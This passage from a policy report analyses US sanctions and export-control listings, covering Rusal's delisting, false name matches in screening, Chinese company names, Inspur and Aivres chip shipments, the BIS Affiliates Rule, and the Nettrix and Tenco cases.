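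Rusal made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium, and banks, traders and customers quickly began to avoid it. Its Hong Kong shares lost about half their value on the next trading day. Within two weeks the price of aluminium peaked about 30 percent higher. On 23 April the Treasury gave customers more time to wind down their business with Rusal and said the company could get relief if Deripaska gave up control. Aluminium prices fell sharply that day.

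The companies and OFAC then negotiated for months. In December the US Treasury (2018) notified Congress that it would lift the sanctions in 30 days, because the companies had agreed to reduce Deripaska's stake to below 50 percent and overhaul their boards. His holding in En+ fell from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent, and he could vote no more than 35 percent of the shares. Some of his shares went to the Russian state bank VTB and some to a charity. Eight of En+'s 12 directors had to be independent, and half the board had to be American or British.

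OFAC removed Rusal and two other companies from its SDN list on 27 January 2019 but kept Deripaska on it. Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019) explains that the companies had to submit to continuing audits, certify their compliance and report to OFAC. Their written agreement with OFAC made the removal conditional on keeping these promises.

Many members of Congress did not believe that Deripaska had lost control of En+. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions, and a similar attempt in the Senate won 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Critics mainly argued that his stake of nearly 45 percent was still very large, especially if the other shareholders were friendly to him. The New York Times reported in January 2019 that Deripaska and his allies would keep a majority of En+, and that the share transfer would free him from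 hundreds of millions of dollars of debt.

The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, defended the agreement by saying that Deripaska and any company he controlled remained under sanctions (WorldECR's *US Treasury pushes ahead with lifting of Deripaska-related sanctions, despite opposition* (2019)). The voting limit and the independent directors also answered part of the criticism by restricting what he could do with the shares he kept, but they could not rule out informal influence over managers or allied shareholders. Audits make such influence riskier, but auditors can see board minutes and payments more easily than private conversations. On the public evidence, Deripaska lost formal control of En+, but it is much less certain that he lost all practical control.

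Deripaska also challenged his own listing in court. He argued that OFAC's legal authority was based on the invasion of Crimea, but that OFAC had listed him for broader reasons. He lost in March 2022 because the executive orders plainly covered the conduct OFAC attributed to him, according to Willkie's *Russian billionaire loses appeal to defeat sanctions* (2022).

### Restructuring is not a correction

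Rusal and En+ met the test for listing in April 2018 because Deripaska owned or controlled En+, and OFAC removed them when the facts changed. Their removal does not mean that OFAC had listed them by mistake, so a count of false positives should exclude them. The count should include a company that OFAC had confused with another, even if that company later sold shares or replaced directors to speed up its removal.

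Restructuring and reforms like those that got Sandvine off the Entity List do little to help a company that officials listed by mistake. If OFAC has the wrong owner on file, selling the real owner's shares does not address the accusation.

Restructuring also requires officials to trust the people who offer it. VFC Solutions (2025), a company that sued after OFAC refused its petition, alleges that OFAC dismissed its potential remedial measures because Alexander Volfovich had made misstatements in his own separate petition. The company in effect calls this guilt by association, and says it was entitled to individual consideration. OFAC's concern is understandable if Volfovich was vouching for the changes. A claim of mistaken identity would depend less on anyone's character, because officials can settle it with passports and company registers.

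Rusal also had an advantage that most listed companies lack. Its removal from world trade raised costs for American and European manufacturers, which gave the Treasury a reason to find a solution. If a small chip distributor offered the same concessions, officials in Washington might feel little urgency to accept them.

For chip controls, the Rusal model would work best where ownership is the only problem, because officials can check a share register and a list of directors. If BIS lists a data centre because of the work its customers do there, officials would not learn much from a change of shareholders about what the chips are computing, and monitoring would have to cover the customers as well.

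### Flagged for a shared name

Removal procedures help only people and companies that are on a list. Banks, credit bureaus and suppliers sometimes mistake a customer for a listed party when they check names, and that customer has no entry to remove. OFAC directs such people to a telephone hotline instead of the petition process.

Sergio Ramirez encountered this kind of error in February 2011, when he tried to buy a car in California. The dealer obtained his credit report from TransUnion, one of the largest American credit bureaus. The report included an alert that his name matched one on OFAC's list, and the dealer refused to sell him the car. His wife bought it in her name.

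TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, although dates of birth would have distinguished many customers from the people on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such alerts. TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the case covered.

A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that only 1,853 members of the group could claim damages for the misleading alerts. The majority held that the other 6,332 had not suffered a concrete injury because no business had seen the alerts in their files. These figures show how many people one crude product could affect, but they are not an error rate, because the case did not measure how many alerts were correct.

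Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which protects individual consumers. A company that a chip supplier mistakes for a listed one cannot rely on the Act.

False alerts are common even with better software, because very few customers are on any list. Suppose a bank screens a million customers, ten of whom are listed, and its software finds all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. The bank would get about 1,000 false alerts and ten true ones, so about 99 percent of its alerts would be wrong. Vendors often quote such rates to sell improvements, but the rates depend heavily on the customers and on how close a match has to be, so no single percentage describes the whole industry.

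Controlled tests provide stronger evidence. Jeffrey Allen and Max Hatfield of the Federal Reserve reported in 2025 that large language models produced 92 percent fewer false alerts on average than the best conventional name-matching method they tried, and found 11 percent more of the true matches. But the models were more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield proposed using them only for difficult cases. Their results suggest that much of the error comes from the matching method and is avoidable, although a test on prepared names cannot measure how many real customers lose business.

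OFAC's own data contribute to the problem. The Treasury acknowledged in July 2026 that older entries sometimes lack details such as a date of birth, which makes screening more burdensome for banks. It added details to 22 entries and resolved 18 cases in which OFAC had accidentally listed the same person or property more than once.

Banks also freeze payments unrelated to any listed party. OFAC expects about 9,700 applications a year for the release of blocked funds, but some of these applicants want permission to recover money that a bank froze correctly. The regulations provide a separate procedure for mistakes, in which applicants submit identity documents and explain the error. Even after one payment is released, another bank's software can make the same mistaken match.

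### Chinese company names

Chinese company names are harder to match when a list gives them in the Latin alphabet. Mandarin has only about 400 distinct syllables, ignoring tone, and company names in pinyin, the standard romanisation, normally leave out the tone marks. Many different characters therefore share a spelling. "Huaxin", for instance, can combine the character for China with one meaning "new", "trust" or "chip", so three unrelated companies with different Chinese names could all be listed as "Huaxin".

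The same Chinese name can also be spelled in different ways in the Latin alphabet. Huaxin Cement is a mainland company and Walsin Lihwa is a Taiwanese maker of cables and steel, but "Huaxin" and "Walsin" represent the same two characters, apart from the simplified writing used on the mainland. Hong Kong companies often use Cantonese spellings, which differ again. Software that compares only letters may miss that two names match in Chinese, while comparing only characters may lead it to treat two unrelated companies as one.

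The other parts of the name are often little help. A typical Chinese company name contains a place, one or two distinctive words, a line of business and a legal form, as in "Beijing Huaxin Technology Co., Ltd." Thousands of companies share everything except the distinctive part. A program that scores the whole name will therefore find many close matches, and one that ignores the common words has only a few letters to compare. Companies also choose their own English names, which may be translations, pinyin or invented brands.

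Mainland Chinese companies have an 18-character registration code that identifies them however their names are spelled. Adding each company's code and its name in Chinese characters to the Entity List would let suppliers clear most innocent customers quickly. It would also have made confusion over addresses like Inspur's less likely, although it would not help with customers that conceal the real buyer. BIS would need to verify each code, since a wrong one would lead suppliers to identify the wrong company with confidence.

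### Why suppliers refuse lawful customers

A supplier that cannot tell whether a name match is correct has good reason to refuse the sale. Under the 2018 export control law, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $1 million order that would earn the supplier $100,000, the maximum is $2 million, so refusal is the safer choice if the supplier puts the chance of that penalty above 5 percent. Legal costs and possible criminal charges give it reason to refuse at even lower odds.

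The supplier does not include the customer's losses in this calculation, because it does not bear them. A start-up that cannot obtain servers might miss a contract worth many times the supplier's profit. The supplier usually does not have to explain its refusal either. Arrow's businesses at least knew that BIS had put their names on the list, but a company with a similar name may simply get no reply to its order.

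Actual penalties are often much lower than the maximum. Under its enforcement guidelines, OFAC can take no action or send a cautionary letter, and it considers whether a company acted recklessly or missed warning signs. This protects a supplier that checks carefully. But an unresolved name match in the supplier's files could later count against it, so a program that produces many alerts gives staff more reasons to reject an order.

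Allen cites research by the legal scholar Aidan Cover on businesses that go beyond what sanctions require because they fear complex rules and severe penalties. Cover found that licences and "comfort letters", in which officials reassure a business about a proposed transaction, were inadequate remedies. This overcompliance may also grow outside the United States, because the 2026 appeals court ruling on Russian metals indicates, according to Morgan Lewis, that OFAC may list foreign buyers, traders and brokers further along a supply chain. These intermediaries would have even more to lose from being listed than from a fine.

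## Inspur and Aivres: affiliates and the 50 percent ownership rule

A supplier may turn away an innocent company because its name resembles an entry on the Entity List. It may also sell lawfully to a company in a listed group, because each entry applies only to the legal person it names. For two years after BIS listed the parent company of the Chinese server maker Inspur, suppliers could still sell many goods to its subsidiaries without a licence. Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, is still not on the list. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to deal with unlisted subsidiaries, but the rule would not cover Aivres even if it were in force.

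### Inspur's subsidiaries

BIS added Inspur Group and 27 other companies to the Entity List on 2 March 2023. The Pentagon had already linked Inspur to China's military in 2020. Intel briefly paused chip sales to Inspur that year, then resumed them because the Pentagon's list carried no sanctions, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur*. The Entity List does restrict sales, but the 2023 entry named only the parent company.

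The group's best-known business, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, was a separate company with shares traded in Shenzhen. Its share price fell 10 percent after the listing, although BIS had not listed it. Al Jazeera's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China’s Inspur* reported that month that suppliers were trying to work out whether they had to stop selling to it. The restrictions did not apply to it automatically, but it had the same corporate address as its parent, and regulators could treat an unlicensed sale as a violation if the goods were likely to reach the parent. A Commerce Department spokesperson said that shipments to related companies were a red flag because of this risk.

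That answer left each supplier to judge for itself. A supplier could ask Inspur Electronic who would use the goods, but it had little means of checking the reply. The doubt concerned only weaker processors and the many other server parts, because suppliers already needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any company in China.

Executives at AMD and Nvidia faced questions about their dealings with Inspur at the time. Two years later, Reuters reported in *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* that it could not immediately establish whether the two companies had continued to supply the subsidiaries. Nvidia declined to comment, and AMD did not immediately respond.

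On 25 March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Inspur Electronic and five other Inspur companies, one of them in Taiwan. It said they had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, in particular by acquiring or trying to acquire American items for government or military projects. BIS did not say when they did this. If the six companies were already doing so in March 2023, when BIS listed their parent, they were false negatives for two years. If they took over the buying because of that listing, it shifted the purchases to other companies in the group without stopping them.

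### Aivres

Aivres sells servers from offices in Silicon Valley. In its August 2023 interim report, Inspur Electronic called its wholly owned American distributor Aivres Systems, according to Asia Times. An earlier filing had called it Inspur Systems. The next annual report, in April 2024, did not mention Aivres or any American operations. The New York Times later found that Aivres had kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*.

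The new name alone is weak evidence of evasion. An American business has ordinary commercial reasons to drop the name of a blacklisted group, and Nvidia, its main supplier, probably still knows the company's earlier identity. Nvidia still ranks Aivres as an "elite" partner, the top tier of its partner programme. In May 2026 Nvidia announced that Aivres was one of more than 20 companies in full production of servers with its next-generation technology.

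Aivres's current ownership is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held a 33 percent stake in it. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports instead that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. A Chinese financial columnist quoted by Asia Times described Aivres as a former subsidiary of Inspur Electronic that had become its sister company. Other Chinese commentators have claimed, without citing any official announcement, that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now fully controls Aivres. The New York Times calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur. These accounts may describe different dates or different levels of the same structure, but a supplier applying an ownership test would need to know which was right.

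In September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation into Aivres's shipments. Its reporters examined thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California, and interviewed more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts. The newspaper analysed trade records with the data company ImportGenius and calculated that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced.

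That averages more than $240 million a month. Trade records are good evidence of what left the United States and where it first went, since exporters have to declare both, but much weaker evidence of who used the computers afterwards. The recipients included Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani, which provide AI cloud services to Chinese companies, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The New York Times found that the data centres' Chinese customers included Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

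The newspaper separately investigated a Chinese company called Maginfra, according to *美國禁令爆大漏洞* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. In six months Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia, and the prices of more than 1,500 of them matched those of high-end AI systems. Chinese universities, some of which do defence research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips. Maginfra has no visible corporate tie to Inspur, but it has a state-owned background, its address is near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur.

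William George, head of research at ImportGenius, found it hard not to see a state-backed network for evading export controls. The evidence supports a suspicion that the two companies are connected, but it does not establish who controls Maginfra. A price can suggest that a product is an AI server, but it does not show which chips are inside.

Inspur, Aivres, Maginfra, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to The New York Times, and Megaspeed offered no comment. AMD, whose technology Aivres also sells, declined to comment. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the company does not support diversion, sells to well-known partners and works with them to ensure that sales comply with US export rules. Four officials told the newspaper anonymously that the government had begun to look into Aivres, but it is unclear how far the inquiry has gone. The government had not accused Aivres of wrongdoing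 by late November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned* (2026).

### Which sales were lawful

The $5.6 billion total covers exports whether or not they broke the rules. The legality of a sale depended on who bought the servers, where they went and whom the buyer was acting for. The table shows how the rules applied between April 2024 and February 2026, before BIS tightened them for Southeast Asia.

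| Transaction | Position at the time |
|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres in California | Lawful in itself, because a sale within the United States is not an export and Aivres is not on the list |
| Aivres exports servers to a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia | Lawful without a licence if no listed company was a party and the operator's ultimate parent was not in China or another restricted country |
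| A Chinese company rents computing power from that data centre | Generally lawful, because the rules controlled the movement of chips and not their use over the internet |
| Someone sends the servers on to China | Unlawful without a licence |
| Any company, in any country, buys the servers on behalf of Inspur Group | Unlawful without a licence |

A sale that looks lawful in the table could still break the rules if the seller knew that a violation would follow. Chinese companies could rent computing power without a licence, which American politicians of both parties called a loophole. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

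News reports have sometimes blurred these distinctions. Aivres sold 32 server racks, holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips, that ended up serving the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the chips are in Jakarta, where an Indonesian company operates them and INF Tech rents them. PC Gamer reports that the chips made their way to China. Both articles summarise the same Wall Street Journal investigation, but the first describes a transaction that was probably lawful and the second one that probably was not. Eastern Mirror reports that Inspur supplied the entire $5.6 billion of technology to China, which the trade records do not establish.

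The hardest legal question is whether Aivres was buying for Inspur. The New York Times reported that Aivres carried on its parent's global business. If Inspur Group placed the orders and used Aivres as its agent, the purchases needed a licence. If Aivres bought and sold on its own account, and Inspur only shared the profits as an owner, the purchases probably did not need one. A licence requirement applies to the parties to a transaction, and a shareholder is not automatically one of them. Shipping records cannot settle this, though emails and contracts between the two companies might.

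BIS could not have added Aivres to the Entity List, because the test for listing exempts US persons, and a company incorporated in California is a US person even if foreigners own all of it. Aivres is not strictly a false negative, since the list was never meant to include companies like it. The government would have to use other powers, such as an order denying export privileges to a company that had broken the rules.

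CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified a second Nvidia customer in California with Chinese owners besides Aivres. This company, RiCloud AI, has a parent based in Shenzhen, Yuxing InfoTech. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's public filings classify its sales to RiCloud as domestic. The authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation either.

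### Biren's new subsidiaries

BIS must identify foreign subsidiaries before it can list them. In October 2023 it listed Shanghai Biren Technology, a designer of AI chips, and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Biren then set up two more, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology and Shanghai Aoyan Technology. Both registered chip design as part of their business, and about a year and a half later neither was on the list, according to Kharon, a company that sells ownership data to exporters and banks. The AI developer Zhipu created a wholly owned subsidiary about five weeks after BIS listed Zhipu itself, and gave it capital of 450 million yuan (about $63 million).

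Companies set up subsidiaries for many reasons, and Kharon did not report that any of these had bought American technology. It said only that the new companies might be able to help their parents. Because they were unlisted, they could buy less sensitive goods, including ordinary servers and some software, that suppliers could not sell to their parents without a licence. Being unlisted did not free them to buy the most advanced chips.

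The cases show why listing subsidiaries one by one is slow. A company can register a new subsidiary in weeks, but BIS has to discover it, gather specific facts about it, vote on listing it and publish the result. BIS listed the six Inspur companies two years after their parent.

### How the rule counts ownership

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has long applied sanctions to subsidiaries automatically. Its 50 percent rule covers any company in which parties on the SDN List together own at least half, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has never named that company. This is one reason the size of Oleg Deripaska's remaining stake in En+ mattered. If he had owned half the shares, the rule would have put En+ back under sanctions even after OFAC removed it from the list.

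The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) adopted the same 50 percent threshold for the Entity List, the Military End-User List, and the bureau's own licence requirements for certain parties on the SDN List. Previously, a listed Chinese company's entry did not cover even its sales office in Malaysia unless the bureau also listed the office or there was information that the goods were for the Chinese company. The Affiliates Rule extended each entry to foreign companies at least half owned by the listed party, and to its offices in every foreign country.

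The calculation starts with the companies on the list. A supplier adds up the shares that listed companies hold in a foreign customer. If the total is at least 50 percent, the customer comes under the rule, and any shares that it holds in other companies then count as well. The supplier repeats this for each company in the chain. In symbols, a foreign company is restricted if

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ 50 percent,

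where each s is the stake of an owner that is either on the list or already restricted by this same test.

Suppose a listed company owns 50 percent of company B, and B owns 50 percent of company C. The rule covers B because of its listed owner. B's full 50 percent stake in C therefore counts, so the rule covers C too. BIS does not multiply the two stakes, even though the listed company's economic interest in C is only 25 percent.

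The result can look odd when the stake in B is slightly smaller. If the listed company owned 49 percent of B, and B owned all of C, the listed company's economic interest in C would be 49 percent, almost twice as large as before. But its stake in B would fall below the threshold, so under OFAC's approach, on which BIS modelled its guidelines, B's stake in C would not count, and C could buy without a licence under the list. This makes sense if the aim is to identify who controls each company, since an owner with half of B can block decisions about what B does with C, but the rule is a poor measure of who profits.

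Stakes also add up across owners. If two listed companies each own 25 percent of another company, their combined stake reaches 50 percent and the rule covers that company, whether or not the two owners cooperate. When the owners' entries differ, BIS applies the most restrictive terms. In its example, one owner's entry requires a licence for all items subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial, while the other's requires a licence only for items on BIS's control list, with case-by-case review. The stricter terms apply to their joint subsidiary even if the owner with the stricter entry holds 15 percent and the other holds 35.

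The Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur owns 33 percent of Aivres, an American company. A stake like that falls outside the rule for two reasons. First, it is below 50 percent, assuming no other listed company owns enough of the rest to bring the total up to that level. Second, the rule covers only foreign companies, so it would not restrict Aivres even if Inspur owned all of it. Aivres would still need a licence to export to Inspur. If Inspur did own all of Aivres, a subsidiary that Aivres set up in Malaysia would probably come under the rule, because it would be a foreign company indirectly owned by a listed one.

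Suppliers often cannot find out exactly how much of a company a listed owner holds, particularly when the company is privately held. BIS added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for a supplier that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner but doesn't know the size of its stake. The supplier must establish the percentage, obtain a licence or find a licence exception before it ships. A licence application must name the listed owner and explain how the supplier tried to determine the owner's share. If BIS finds that listed owners hold less than half in total, it returns the application with a note that no licence is required.

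A supplier that knows of no listed owner gets no such warning, but it is still liable if one turns out to own half the customer. BIS considers the supplier's knowledge only when it sets the penalty. The law firm Wiley notes in *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule* that BIS says suppliers have an "affirmative duty" to determine ownership. Screening a customer's name is no longer enough, because the government's combined screening list does not include the affiliates.

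### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 without prior notice or public comment. BIS gave 60-day permission for some trade, including sales to affiliates in certain allied countries and to some joint ventures with American or allied companies. The rule stopped applying before the 60 days were over.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The agency's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) also wrote the restrictions back into the regulations with effect from 10 November 2026, so they would return unless officials acted again. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it until 10 January 2027. BIS has not yet answered the comments it invited on the original rule, and says it will consider them in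 future rulemaking.

While the 50 percent rule is suspended, the older standard applies, so a new subsidiary of a listed company is again unrestricted unless BIS names it. BIS suspended the rule for reasons other than a fault in it, and said in the 2025 suspension that it would continue to evaluate the security interests at stake.

The best-known estimate of the rule's reach comes from WireScreen, a data company that traces the ownership of Chinese businesses. It mapped the shareholdings of listed companies as of 18 October 2025 and found more than 20,000 companies above the ownership threshold. It calculated that the rule increased the number of restricted companies more than fifteenfold. About a third of the listed companies had at least one active subsidiary above the threshold.

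A fifteenfold increase to 20,000 implies a starting point of about 1,300 companies. The estimate evidently covers only China, because 1,300 is close to the roughly 1,100 Chinese parties on the Entity List reported in The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*, and far below the list's total of about 3,400. As a count of potential chip customers, 20,000 is too high because it includes companies that have closed or lost their registration and so cannot buy chips. But the total could be too low if WireScreen missed owners who had concealed their shares.

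Before BIS issued the rule, Kharon produced a broader but vaguer estimate of many thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Both companies sell ownership data, so they benefit when exporters believe there are many hidden affiliates. Their point is still plausible, since a single large group can have many subsidiaries. Huawei had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the Entity List's restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to The Wire China, which used data from its sister company, WireScreen.

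BIS estimated that the rule would bring only 245 more licence applications a year, about one for every 80 companies in WireScreen's count. Many affiliates probably buy nothing covered by American export rules. But suppliers also tend not to apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse, so the rule could prevent a lot of trade while producing few applications.

### The case for automatic coverage

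BIS's main argument for automatic coverage was that listed companies could create new foreign companies faster than the agency could list them. Each new subsidiary required another investigation and another rule. Automatic coverage would have applied to Biren's two new companies from the day Biren registered them, if it owned at least half of each. It also spares officials from proving again, for every subsidiary, what they have already found about its parent.

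Some unlisted subsidiaries do work that would justify a listing of their own. In September 2025, BIS listed Shanghai Suochen, which sells engineering software, and one of its direct subsidiaries for developing software for military customers. Kharon then found several unlisted companies further down the ownership chain that had done business for years with military users, including China's army. These companies look like false negatives that an ownership rule would have covered without anyone having to discover their contracts.

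The rule moves much of the compliance cost from the government to suppliers, as The Japan Times noted when BIS issued it. BIS anticipated this concern, pointing out that exporters should already be tracing ownership for OFAC's 50 percent rule. Suppliers can use the same method, but those that have checked their customers for owners on the SDN List still have to check for owners on the Entity List, and Chinese ownership records can be hard to obtain. A large chip company can buy the information from a vendor, while a small distributor may find it cheaper to stop selling to unfamiliar Chinese customers.

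BIS could reduce this cost by publishing the affiliates it knows about. It said it might issue guidance on particular companies, as OFAC does, and could add some of them to the Entity List. Even an incomplete official register would help suppliers, as long as BIS made clear that a company missing from it could still be restricted.

A more serious objection is that the Affiliates Rule can restrict companies that have done nothing wrong. Officials need specific facts about a company's conduct or the risk it poses before they can list it, but the rule covers an affiliate because listed companies own at least half of it. Kharon found hundreds of affected subsidiaries in the European Union and Britain, and the rule is likely to affect makers of older chips, aircraft parts and medical equipment, among others. A maker of hospital scanners that is half owned by a listed company might never have passed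 anything to its owner. Restricting it would be correct under the ownership test but might be a false positive under the conduct and risk test that BIS applied to its owner.

Such a company also has less due process than one on the list. BIS publishes no notice naming the company or explaining what it did, so the company might learn of the restriction only when a supplier refuses an order. It can ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it from its owner's entry on the ground that it does not pose a significant risk of diversion. The agencies must agree unanimously, as they must to remove a company from the list. BIS expected 35 such requests a year under its two lists, which would be a tiny fraction of the affected companies.

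China's commerce ministry condemned the rule about an hour after its release. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50%Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule*, the ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and seriously harming the companies concerned. The ministry has an obvious interest in objecting, but the merit of the complaint about companies that have not been accused of anything does not depend on who makes it.

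BIS could better protect innocent affiliates while keeping automatic coverage. It could leave the restriction in place while an affiliate seeks an exclusion, but commit to a decision within a fixed period and let a majority of the committee grant the exclusion. It could also exempt categories of goods that would be of little use to the listed owner. Either change would require officials to accept some added risk of diversion, because a parent could later instruct an honest subsidiary to divert goods.

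### Stakes just below half

Any fixed threshold gives owners a reason to stay below it. If a listed company owns half of a subsidiary and sells 1 percent of it, the rule no longer covers the subsidiary, although the same people may still run it. A share register would not show whether the other shareholders are independent investors or friends of the listed company, which is what Deripaska's critics suspected about En+.

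Majority ownership is also an imprecise test of control in a publicly traded company like Inspur Electronic. When a company has many small shareholders, its largest shareholder can often choose the directors with far less than half the shares. BIS called Inspur Electronic a subsidiary of Inspur Group in 2025 but did not state the size of the group's stake, so it is unclear whether the Affiliates Rule would have closed the two-year gap in Inspur's case.

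To address smaller stakes, BIS treated a significant minority holding, or an overlap between two companies' boards, as a red flag. The committee can also list a foreign company below the threshold if it has specific facts about that company. BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. A 25 percent threshold would catch more companies that a listed shareholder controls in practice, but also more in which it is only a passive investor, and owners would have the same incentive to stay just below it, at 24 percent. A test based on control would fit the rule's purpose better, but suppliers can check shareholdings far more easily than they can find out who controls a company.

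Private companies have begun to use similar tests. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic barred customers that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. The test applies whether or not a government has listed the owner, and wherever the customer operates, including in the United States. A Californian subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese company would therefore fail Anthropic's test but remain outside the Affiliates Rule. A company with a 33 percent Chinese owner would not reach Anthropic's threshold either, although Anthropic's policy also addresses control.

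## Nettrix, Tenco and Sophgo: successor firms, new names and intermediaries

The Affiliates Rule is based on shareholdings, so it would not cover a company founded by a listed firm's former managers without the firm's money. The Chinese server maker Nettrix appears to be such a company, and BIS did not list it for more than five years. A listed company can also trade under a new name, as the electronics distributor Tenco did, or obtain goods through a company that nobody has linked to it. BIS listed the chip designer Sophgo partly because it saw a risk that Sophgo's goods would reach Huawei.

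### Nettrix and Sugon

BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in June 2019 for building machines used by the Chinese military. That December, Qin Xiaoning, until then a Sugon vice president, led about 200 former Sugon employees in founding Nettrix, according to Asia Times (2024). Two other senior managers at Nettrix had each spent more than a decade at Sugon. Asia Times wrote that the group wanted to keep its access to American processors, but it did not quote anyone at Nettrix saying so.

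By December 2022 Nettrix had more than 100 suppliers, including Intel and Nvidia. In 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of servers built around graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. The United States only began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China as a whole in October 2022, so for nearly three years Nettrix could buy chips that suppliers could not sell to Sugon without a licence. Once those restrictions began, being unlisted helped Nettrix mainly with buying weaker chips, other server parts and software.

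*With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, an August 2024 New York Times investigation by Swanson and Fu, reported that Chinese executives had bypassed the restrictions by creating a new server maker, which The Decoder identifies as Nettrix. According to Asia Times's summary, all of Nettrix's top executives had come from Sugon, and they still shared a complex in Kunshan with Sugon and other companies owned by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Procurement documents showed that Nettrix had sold servers to several of the same organisations as Sugon.

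Asia Times also found that a 2021 Sugon marketing brochure mentioned Nettrix, and that Qin belonged to an investment partnership with Sugon's president and one of its senior vice presidents. The partnership owned 12.86 percent of Hygon, a Chinese chip designer under US restrictions. Asia Times called the two executives Qin's bosses, but their shared investment in Hygon does not show that they run Nettrix.

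Nettrix said that it had not helped Sugon bypass the restrictions, did not belong to a network connected to the Academy and had broken no rules with its sales. Sugon had told investors in February 2024 that it did business with Nettrix but had no shareholding ties to it. That is compatible with most of the evidence, since managers can carry on a business at a new firm without their old employer owning any of it. Sugon also said that it had laid off hundreds of people after its listing, which could innocently explain why so many of them worked elsewhere, but not why there was a shared complex. Nettrix has never published a list of its shareholders, so outsiders cannot check who owns it.

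The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Nettrix on 25 March 2025, less than eight months after the newspaper's investigation. Its stated reasons were that Nettrix had helped develop Chinese exascale supercomputers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, and had provided Sugon with "significant manufacturing capabilities". BIS did not mention Nettrix's founders or the Kunshan complex. It also did not accuse Nettrix of passing American chips to Sugon, although Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reported that Nettrix and three other companies had supplied Sugon with Intel and Nvidia hardware.

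Qin was giving interviews about the new company by April 2020, so disguise does not explain the delay. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary at the time of the investigation, blamed limited resources, citing BIS's annual budget of $191 million. She called enforcement "an enormously difficult job" and said she had no illusion that her department was doing it perfectly.

### Tenco's changing names

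Tenco has distributed circuits, capacitors and other electronic components since 1996, according to Iran Watch's *Shenzhen Tenco Technology Co., Ltd*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it to the Entity List in May 2019, with three other companies, for trying to obtain American goods that would ultimately support Iran's military and its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List, Revision of an Entry* (2019) gave three aliases for the company, two of which contained "Tenco".

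BIS added a fourth alias in December 2022 and three more in July 2024. The full entry now includes Redd Forest Technology Company Limited and three versions of a name beginning "Shenzhen Yikeshu" or "Shenzhen Qianhai Yikeshu" (Federal Register, *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List*, 2024). A program that compares spellings would not connect any of these with Tenco. Two of the versions are identical except that one ends in "You Xian" and the other in "You Xia". *Youxian* is Chinese for "limited", so the shorter one is probably the same name with its end cut off.

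In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Koren and Spicher (2026) describe these amendments as responses to name changes in 2022 and 2024. BIS said only that it was adding aliases. It did not say when Tenco began using them, so BIS may have reacted within weeks or taken years.

The restrictions apply to a listed company as a legal person, so they remain in force when it changes its name. Anyone who sells to Tenco under its new name without a licence breaks the rules, even unknowingly. Adding the new alias to the list therefore mainly serves to warn suppliers about a restriction that already applied.

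If an "alias" is really a new company with the same people behind it, BIS extends the restrictions to another legal person without explaining what that company has done. This can happen by mistake, since Arrow's six aliases turned out to be separate businesses. For mainland companies, registration codes would help distinguish a renamed company from a new one, because a company keeps its code when it changes its name and a new company receives a new one.

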